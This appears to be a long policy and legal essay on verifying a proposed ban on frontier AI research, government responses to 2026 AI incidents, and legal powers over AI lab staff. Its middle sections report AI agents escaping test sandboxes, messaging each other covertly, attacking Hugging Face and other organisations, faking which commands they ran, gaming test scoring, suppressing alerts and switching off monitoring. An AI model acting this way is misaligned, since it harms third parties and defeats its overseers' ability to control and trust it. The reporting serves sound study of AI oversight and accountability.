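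An asylum offer helps only a scientist who can reach another country. China's requirement that leading AI staff and some of their relatives get approval to travel could prevent scientists from leaving. Article X would forbid China from restricting someone's movements to punish them for informing. A rule that applied to all AI staff would be harder to challenge, even though it would have the same effect on a potential informant.

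### How many people would governments have to watch?

Scher and colleagues think that Article IX is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. The number depends greatly on whom one includes:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the industry |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Lists of contributors to six AI models, rounded up |
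| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About a million | Total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of Hugging Face and students of a popular online course |

The six contributor lists contain 2,708 names, so nearly half of the 5,000 is an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. Scher (2025) had put the number at only 1,000 or 2,000 in a talk a few months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The estimate of hundreds is weaker still, because it rests mainly on a remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. People he would not trust with that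 budget might also succeed if given the chance.

Even so, a government could cope with numbers of this size. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 100 interviews a week, while interviewing everyone who attends the top conferences would take more than 1,300. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, Scher settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

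### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether people are obeying a research ban. He sorts them into four groups: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how monitored chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group, he informally ranks them by their benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28, including teaching researchers the rules, would not detect violations but might make other countries more confident that the ban is being obeyed.

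Whistleblowers come first among the ways of finding secret projects. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence gathering comes next, starting with known targets before trying to identify unknown ones. Agencies might notice a company hiring staff or renting chips, or talk to people close to a researcher.

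Scher ranks interviews fourth. Inspectors would try to establish whether a researcher had done forbidden work since the ban began. Without documents, they would have little to compare her answers with, so search warrants, which he ranks fifth, would help. Research is difficult and scientists benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search of their files and computers may well find evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. This would stop local police from being lenient with their own scientists and foreign officials from searching whomever they liked.

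He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country cannot refuse a short-notice inspection, although no country has ever demanded one. The 2025 draft is weaker because the Executive Council would have to approve such inspections by consensus. The Council would begin with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

Lie detection is the seventh of Scher's eight proposed measures. He suggests funding research to improve it and using it on high-risk researchers and on officials who would probably know about a secret project. He accepts that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. The National Research Council reached a similar view, although its calculation for the weapons laboratories shows that such an investigation would begin with many innocent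 people.

The last proposal in the group is for sting operations. Undercover officers would pose as recruiters for a secret project to find researchers willing to join, or as buyers seeking chips for such a project to find people willing to sell them. A successful sting would show that someone was willing to accept an illegal offer, but not that a real secret project existed. Stings might work better as a deterrent, because real recruiters would struggle to convince anyone that they were not police officers. Stings could also discourage whistleblowing if researchers who received suspicious offers feared they were already under investigation.

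The second group concerns organisations such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which would have to stop frontier research but could keep running their existing models. Scher ranks automated review of their code first for this group. An AI system would look for forbidden methods and report only findings relevant to the ban, so inspectors would not need to read trade secrets.

The second proposal is resident auditors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, including Davis-Besse, where they were present while acid ate through the lid of the reactor.

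The third measure is monitoring software on work devices. Many companies and government agencies already record what employees do on their computers, but they do not usually let outside inspectors oversee the recording. Automated analysis could make the monitoring less intrusive for innocent employees, but somebody would still have to decide what the software collected and who could see the data.

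Attestations rank sixth. At least five employees from different parts of a company would periodically sign a statement that nobody there was doing or planning forbidden research. Scher considers this cheap but useless against a highly competent violator. It would probably help most in a prosecution, because it is easier to prove that someone signed a false statement than to prove the purpose of an experiment. But prosecutors might still have to show that the signer knew the statement was false, which the regulator could not show in David Geisen's case.

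Scher puts controlled workplaces last of his twelve measures. Researchers would work in secured rooms without their own phones or laptops, and inspectors would check entry logs and network traffic, much as some employers do to catch staff with a second job. He would use them only if governments thought software alone would not stop researchers from evading the rules. They would make the job much less attractive, and researchers could still think about forbidden work at home.

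Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best inside declared companies. Governments could introduce interviews, attestations and whistleblower schemes quickly, while many of the technical checks need further research. He is uncertain whether all these measures together would be enough. In his 2025 talk, he called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of the plan.

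### How much research would a ban stop?

Most of the effect would come from people obeying the law. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies avoid serious crimes and investors would withdraw. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

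Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more optimistic. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They offer no data for this either. If 99.9 per cent of the 5,000 staff at leading companies stopped, five would remain. Scher's range would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 full-time staff, and 500 is about the number the industry thinks is critical to frontier development. A ban could therefore deter nearly everyone and still fail if a government gathered the remaining researchers in one secret project and gave them enough chips.

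### Small experiments and automated research

Researchers do not always need many chips to develop new methods. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods required less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, and the treaty would let people keep up to 16 without monitoring. Governments could detect such experiments only through the people involved, for example if a colleague informed on the researchers.

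He replies that an idea which works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. Researchers need many more chips to test it at that scale, and inspectors are more likely to notice them. This should slow a secret project considerably, but its members could store up promising ideas and test them after the ban ended or their government left the treaty.

The greater difficulty is that AI systems are beginning to do the research themselves. In his 2025 talk, Scher said that tracking researchers made sense as long as humans did most of the work. By June 2026 he thought AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty came into force. People can copy an AI researcher at almost no cost and may be able to run smaller versions on ordinary computers. A secret project would then need few scientists, though it would still need chips.

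Replacing human researchers with AI systems would weaken nearly all the personnel measures. An employment register cannot show that a physicist with an ordinary university job has a thousand AI systems doing research in a basement. A project with 10 human members also has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 500, and its leader can more easily choose 10 people he trusts. The few people who remain would matter more, including technicians and suppliers who know where the chips are. Investigators would probably learn more from the operator of an unregistered data centre than from a well-known AI scientist.

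Scher points out that monitoring AI systems would raise fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could read everything that AI systems write while doing research without invading anyone's privacy. But they could do this only for systems running on chips they knew about, and Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem.

Speed also matters. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which examines a related proposal, warns that a country breaking an agreement could use millions of AI systems as good as human experts, and that a delay of days in stopping it could be fatal. By comparison, inspectors in Iraq took months to arrange a handful of private interviews.

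### The burden on people who have broken no rule

Article IX would apply to people because of work that was legal when they did it. MIRI's researchers think the halt might have to last decades, so an engineer who left a frontier company at 30, before the treaty began, might have to keep explaining his jobs to American and Chinese officials until he retired. Good behaviour would not end the monitoring, because he would be monitored for what he knows.

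Most of the people monitored would be innocent. The more people the ban deterred, the fewer violators there would be to find, so innocent people would make up a larger share of those flagged by an unreliable check.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the mechanisms to repress political opponents, suppress legitimate research or leak secrets. A government that wanted to silence a critical scientist could accuse her of working on something prohibited. They argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a private company could build a superintelligence that gave between one and ten people unrivalled power. They suggest limiting the abuse of a ban through international control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them.

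Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site. Governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and they think one more ban would make little difference to state power. Because frontier AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, a ban now would not have to intrude on ordinary people, though one in ten years might. This answer is reasonable for the average citizen but not for the thousands of researchers the treaty would single out. It matters more to them how they could challenge an official's suspicion, and Article IX provides no right of appeal.

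Scher has also suggested limiting where researchers can go. In his 2025 talk he raised the objection that AI researchers should have freedom of movement. He answered that the United States already tries hard to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting, and that governments could use the same methods for AI. Intelligence officers accept such restrictions when they take the job, but Qian Xuesen, whom the United States kept from leaving the country for five years, had not agreed to them.

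Some critics outside MIRI think a ban could make the danger worse. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post about the book's proposals, argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 90 per cent should worry about this. It warns that a ban on development and publication would make it more likely that an underground laboratory built superintelligence first. That laboratory might also know less about safety, because the ban could slow safety research or keep its results secret.

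One answer to the first part of this objection is that the treaty's limits on chips would make an underground laboratory slower than today's companies. The second part is harder to answer. Research that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them more useful, and the treaty would leave officials to decide when such work had become prohibited. Cautious scientists might drop it, as some biologists may have done when the American rules on dangerous virus research were unclear.

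### Adapting the plans to follow an incident

MIRI's proposals are designed for a preventive halt, and a government would have to change them considerably before using them after an accident. The proposed interviews are meant to discover whether anyone has broken a ban. After an accident, investigators would need to find the cause, and a promise not to punish staff for their answers would help. The draft asks countries to set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make unintentionally, similar to aviation's reporting schemes, but it does not promise those researchers immunity.

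An inquiry into one company's test would also concern different people, namely the engineers who built and supervised the test and perhaps the managers who approved it. It would give no reason to track the careers of 5,000 people at other companies. Its restrictions could end with the inquiry, unless investigators found that a particular person was dangerous.

Some of the mechanisms would be useful only if they were in place before an accident. Companies would need to have been keeping records of experiments and code changes, and a monitoring program installed afterwards could not recover what engineers had typed earlier. Governments could require such records without banning research.

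They would also have to widen the protection for whistleblowers. Article X covers reports of treaty violations and of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. It might not cover an employee who reported that her company's AI agents had broken into another firm's computers.

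## What governments did about AI companies and their staff in 2026

Governments responded to the AI break-ins of 2026 mainly by demanding information from the companies and taking OpenAI to court. By early December no authority had publicly charged an employee of an AI company over a break-in, barred one from working or forced one to testify. The restrictions that did affect AI staff that year were not reactions to an accident. In June the United States cut foreign nationals off from two AI models, and over the year China tightened its control of foreign travel by its leading AI specialists.

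### The break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could attack computer systems. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), OpenAI gave the agents 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be sealed, but all of them could reach a service on OpenAI's servers that supplied software packages. OpenAI had misconfigured this service, and the agents used it to pass messages to one another and, on 9 July, to get onto the internet.

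The agents then spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company as a concerned customer, and announced five days later that the agents were OpenAI's own.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the incident. They spent six days at the company and took no payment from it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also found ways to make it look as if they had run different commands. METR thought the agents were trying mainly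 to learn how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers.

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that several of its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, the first as early as April. One model had tried to get at money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* said that the damage appears to have been limited, and that the models' ability to escape was more worrying than what they had done once they were out.

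### Questions from Washington and elsewhere

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a six-page letter with 16 questions, and asked for answers and records by 1 October (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). The letter was only a request. Congress has broad power to investigate, but OpenAI would have had to comply only if the Senate had followed the letter with a subpoena.

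Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR's work could not settle this, because its researchers looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not try to establish when OpenAI had found out. They noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so OpenAI could have noticed a problem about two months earlier. Computer records can show when a warning appeared, but an investigator would probably have to question the staff to learn who read it and why that person let the test go on.

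Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had already investigated at length and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. Members of Congress also introduced or announced several bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. As described, these bills target models and companies, not named staff.

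The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed around the start of October that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Its main power in such cases is over unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act against a company that had exaggerated how safely it tested its models, but the law does not cover whether a particular engineer is fit to run a test.

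California alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Australia's parliament held a hearing. Its committees can take evidence and recommend changes, but they cannot punish a company for a computer break-in and would struggle to compel a witness who stayed in California to testify.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing Bonta's office, dates the subpoena to September, while other reports date it to October. OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter but no documents, according to YAC News. By the time Bonta sued on 16 November, he had received some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages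 to outsiders. He called this stonewalling.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by telling the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, and Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

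Bonta needs to show that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and he relies partly on earlier events. He alleges that for about six weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers, and that agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are the company's own reports of losing control, not confirmed attacks.

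OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. He also said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. His full statement is in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint has some force, since Anthropic's models broke into more than one organisation. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic too, so other lawsuits may follow. Pointing to competitors that made the same mistake is also a weak defence if OpenAI saw the warnings and carried on.

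Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary reports. He cites its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a November research report which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers can use such findings to prevent incidents, but a company lawyer who sees a prosecutor quote them in a complaint may advise publishing less next time. An engineer who read the order against David Geisen might similarly have hesitated to talk to investigators about Davis-Besse. However, voluntary reporting had left more than 50 of OpenAI's incidents out of public view, and Bonta obtained the total by asking for it.

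The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the nuisance, return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state would have to prove the number of violations at trial. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named OpenAI bodies, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting misleading statements to users separately could produce a much larger sum. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more to OpenAI, and would also bind the employees who do the testing.

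The complaint names no individual. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit; OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls; and "Does 1-100", placeholders for people the state may identify and add later. Californian lawyers routinely include Does, so their presence does not mean that Bonta plans to sue engineers. No court had ruled on his allegations when the case was filed, and no later step in the case had become public by early December.

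### Florida and Sam Altman

Florida did name an individual when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Altman personally, along with five OpenAI entities, on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages with ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state asked for damages, an injunction, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $10,000 for each violation. The complaint mainly concerned ChatGPT's effect on users, especially children. The case went to federal court for a time, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

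On 28 September Uthmeier cited the break-ins in a 39-page motion that expanded his requests to the court. He asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued, to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless independent outsiders had approved them and supplied safeguards. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, marketing it as safe or reliable, or presenting it as having human feelings.

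To support his motion, Uthmeier cited Altman's speech to the UN Security Council five days earlier, in which Altman said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will stay in control (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). He also cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had resigned three weeks earlier, as saying that neither company was acting responsibly (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

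According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the motion asks the court to block both OpenAI and Altman from developing models without these safeguards. An order binding Altman personally would be the closest measure in the AI cases to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) exclusion orders. It would be milder, because he could still work on any model that outsiders had approved. A judge would also have to consider the request before any restriction took effect, a protection that Geisen lacked.

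Uthmeier argues that, under Florida law, a state enforcing a statute that authorises injunctions has to show only that it is substantially likely to win. A private person usually must also show that irreparable harm would follow without the order. The state's lower burden may be enough for a rule about selling ChatGPT to children in Florida, but it looks like weak grounds for a Florida judge to supervise research in San Francisco in a case that began over something else. The court could grant the first request and refuse the second. No ruling on the motion had become public by early December.

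| Inquiry | Legal basis | Target | Remedy sought | Latest public step by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee | Congress's power to investigate | OpenAI | Answers and documents | Replies due on 1 October |
| FTC | Probably its power over unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | None at this stage | FTC confirmed that it was investigating |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Two OpenAI bodies and 100 unnamed defendants | Injunction, end to the nuisance, repayment, profits and penalties | Lawsuit filed on 16 November |
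| Florida | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, nuisance and others | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | Injunction, damages, profits and penalties | Motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September |

### Criminal investigation

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September that his bureau should focus on people with criminal intent and could not punish someone who had built a model lawfully if a criminal then took it and changed it. His example does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which the developer itself lost control of a model during a test, without a criminal taking it over. By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation of any of the break-ins. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

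Former Justice Department officials disagree about how far that might reach. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Kiran Raj said that it would be a stretch to say the companies had intended the attacks, and that a court would find it hard to attribute an agent's apparent intentions to its developer. Michael Zweiback thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of one. To prosecute an engineer rather than a company, the government would also have to prove what she knew, and the NRC's case against Geisen failed on that point.

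Florida has been running a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI since April. Prosecutors want to know whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

### The OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs

The clearest case of AI staff facing consequences for their own conduct came from an employer. Around the start of October, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying that an internal investigation had confirmed that they mishandled information outside company procedures and broke "the trust essential to our work". The company also described a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data had treated its research. It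 did not accuse the three researchers of causing a break-in.

OpenAI did not say what the information was or what the three had done with it. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News did not include a response from the researchers, so OpenAI's account is the only detailed one, and it omits the facts an outsider would need to judge whether the company was right.

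OpenAI's statements are consistent with two very different events. The three may have passed on details of how to build more powerful models, which would be a good reason to dismiss them, whoever received the details. Or they may have told safety specialists about a danger that OpenAI was slow to disclose. OpenAI said that its safety teams see internal findings that require deep trust, and that colleagues could not work together without that trust. Because of this access, those teams are also the most likely to know about incidents that the company has not published.

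California protects some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger to public authorities or to people inside the company with authority over the problem. The protection does not cover reports to outside research groups. A researcher who had taken evidence of such a danger to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would have been in a much stronger legal position than one who gave it to a charity.

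OpenAI's action did not stop other laboratories from hiring the three. But they lost their jobs while several authorities were investigating what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and colleagues with useful information may decide it is safer not to share it outside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI acted fairly, because the colleagues may not know the details either. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. Signing a public letter is less risky than handing over a document, but it also gives investigators less information.

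### The Commerce Department's June letter

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter that cut off access to two AI models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, until 30 June. Anthropic's models had already begun breaking into outside organisations, but the company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the break-ins cannot have been the reason for the letter.

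The letter follows the same idea as the deemed export rule, which the Commerce Department also administers. Under that rule, a foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines whether a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with them, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, people the country has accepted as refugees, or published information.

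The deemed export rule ordinarily covers technical information, such as a model's source code or how the company trained it. People who only use the finished model do not usually receive that information. The June letter cut people off from the models themselves, so it seems to have gone further than a normal deemed export restriction, at least for users outside the company. The difference is smaller for staff who work on a model every day, because they can hardly do their jobs without learning how it works.

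Foreign engineers who lost access in June kept what they already knew, so the letter could only stop them from learning more. Withdrawing Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 had the same effect. The government then stopped Qian from leaving the country for five years, while the June restriction lasted less than a month and did not prevent anyone from travelling. A longer restriction could still do harm, because a company might have to keep a foreign specialist away from a model whose safeguards she had designed, and she might accept an offer from a laboratory abroad that would let her work.

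The June letter also did not apply to Americans, so a citizen who wanted to sell a model's secrets kept his access even though foreign colleagues with no such intention lost theirs.

### Vetting foreign staff

On 8 July, eight days after the restriction ended, Khawam and Schnabel published their proposal to vet researchers by individual risk. Such vetting would be fairer than a restriction by nationality, because it would depend on each employee's own circumstances. It would also be closer to how the United States treats biologists who work with dangerous pathogens, whom the FBI checks individually.

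Individual checks still make mistakes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies was passing secrets to another government, and that vetting was as accurate as the polygraph in the National Research Council's example, which flagged 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of everyone else. Vetting would flag four of the five spies and about 800 loyal employees. That still looks better than excluding all foreigners, which would miss every American spy and shut out every loyal foreigner. How much better depends on what happens to the 800. If a company interviews them and checks their explanations, most will lose a few hours. If it quietly moves them to less sensitive work, vetting becomes another form of exclusion. This may happen to foreign staff more often, because the checks look for ties to other countries and people who grew up abroad have more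 of them.

Vetting would not have prevented the July attack either. According to YAC News, OpenAI had misconfigured a shared service, and an engineer with a clean background could have made that mistake. Nobody has suggested that a disloyal employee let the company's agents out.

### China's travel controls

China has long required many officials and employees of state companies to get permission before they travel abroad. In 2026 it extended this practice to AI specialists at private firms, and later to some executives' families.

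In July, China's State Council, its cabinet, published separate rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, lists several of the grounds. Officials can stop citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, or if the citizens have violated rules on importing and exporting technology. A person who engages in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after returning to China.

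The grounds are broad enough to affect an AI engineer who has done nothing unusual for her profession. If she discusses an unpublished training method with a foreign colleague at a conference, an official might regard that as an unauthorised export of technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the definitions are vague and easily adjusted, and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, thought the rules signalled that China would act against leaks in sensitive areas. Even if there are few bans, engineers who are unsure what is allowed may decline conference invitations.

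China has already prevented the scientist He Jiankui from going abroad after he finished his sentence. For AI staff, the travel approvals are probably the more important control, because officials can require them without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

Requiring approval for a spouse and children to travel makes it harder for a specialist to leave for good. He may still get permission to attend a meeting in California, but he has a strong reason to come back if his family has to stay in Shanghai. The Soviet Union gained a similar hold over German rocket engineers when it took their families there with them in 1946. The relatives may know nothing about AI, so keeping them in China may not directly protect any secrets.

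### Who could object

| | US letter of June 2026 | China's travel approvals | China's exit-ban rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's staff | Leading private-sector AI staff and some executives' families | Citizens who meet one of the listed grounds |
| What they lost | Access to two models | The freedom to travel without permission | Permission to leave China |
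| Reason | Control of technology exports | Keeping know-how from the United States, according to unnamed sources | National sovereignty, security and development |
| Duration | Until 30 June | No public end date | Six months to three years for illegal activities abroad |

The American rules give anyone directly harmed by a Commerce Department decision 45 days to appeal to a senior official in the same department. The June restriction lasted less than 45 days, so an employee could have lost and regained access before the deadline to appeal. The courts offer less help than they do against most agencies, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. An employee could still sue the government for violating her constitutional rights, but few people would do so over a restriction that lasted a few weeks.

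In China, people can generally ask a higher authority to reconsider an official decision and can then sue. These rights are of little use to someone who does not know about the decision, and some people have learned that they were under an exit ban only at the airport. Travel approvals are even harder to contest when officials leave a request unanswered instead of formally refusing it. An engineer may also hesitate to sue a government that her employer depends on.

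Neither China's travel approvals nor the family rule has a public procedure for deciding when someone's knowledge is too old to protect. The Soviet authorities moved their German specialists to unclassified work for a year or more before letting them go home. AI methods change quickly, so an engineer may know little that a rival could use after a similar time away from a frontier project. If China only wants to protect know-how, it could let such people travel freely again after a fixed period away from sensitive work.

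## What the law allows against the staff of an AI laboratory

Early one Monday, AI agents escape from a test at a Californian company and disable the patient records and drug cabinets of 40 hospitals. About 400 of the company's technical staff had some role in the system, such as preparing data, writing code or running servers. Twelve people ran the project, and one of them had dismissed a warning in the test logs two weeks earlier. Nobody intended any harm. Copies of the agents may still be running on rented computers outside the company's control.

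The incident is hypothetical, but American law already determines much of what officials could do to these 400 people. Officials have strong powers to obtain records and testimony, but very little power to restrict someone they cannot accuse of a crime.

### The first day

The company has to preserve its records, including staff messages and test logs, without waiting for an order, because American courts impose this duty on anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can penalise a company that carelessly loses electronic evidence. If the company destroyed the evidence deliberately, the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable to the company. A person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

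Staff may also have discussed the test on private accounts. Federal investigators can require an email or cloud provider to keep a copy of an account for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval for this, but they generally need a warrant to read the messages. Such a request could have preserved the emails in David Morens's private Gmail account.

Investigators who want to search the project head's home must show a judge probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime. She need not be a suspect, but there must be a crime, and an accident may not involve one. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally break into or damage a computer. An engineer who carelessly let AI agents escape probably did neither.

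FBI agents can ask any of the 400 staff for an interview that day, and any of them can refuse. Lying to the agents carries up to five years in prison. Some staff may talk willingly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Senator Mark Warner said he had spoken with its employees, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The company has more leverage than the FBI, because a private employer can usually dismiss people who refuse to answer its lawyers. It also controls whether those interviews stay confidential, and may later give prosecutors the notes in return for better terms.

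An injunction is the quickest way to restrict what all 400 employees do at work. A hospital or an attorney general can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can grant without hearing the company if waiting would cause irreparable harm. In federal court such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds the company and its officers, agents and employees once they have actual notice of it, and an email from a manager would be enough notice. If the judge orders the company to stop running the model, an engineer who knows about the order and restarts the model could be fined or jailed for contempt, even if the order doesn't name her.

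The order mainly binds staff while they act for the company. John Staff, a salesman, left an employer that was under an injunction and started his own business. In 1930 a federal appeals court held that the order did not cover what he did there independently. To bind the project head after she resigns, the hospitals would have to sue her as well, or show that she was still acting together with the company.

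### The first month

By the second week, federal prosecutors have opened a grand jury investigation. A grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 citizens who hear evidence in secret and decide whether to charge anyone. In practice, prosecutors issue its subpoenas, and a judge reviews a subpoena only if the recipient objects. Any of the 400 staff may have to appear, and their lawyers must wait outside the room.

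The Fifth Amendment still allows witnesses to refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, whether before a grand jury, in a civil case or at a congressional hearing. A company has no such right, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally.

If a witness refuses to testify, prosecutors can give her immunity and, with approval from senior Justice Department officials, ask a judge to order her to testify. The judge must agree if the request meets the statute's conditions. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government need only promise not to use her testimony, or anything it learns from it, against her. It can still prosecute her for the events she testifies about, but it must prove that all its evidence came from an independent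 source.

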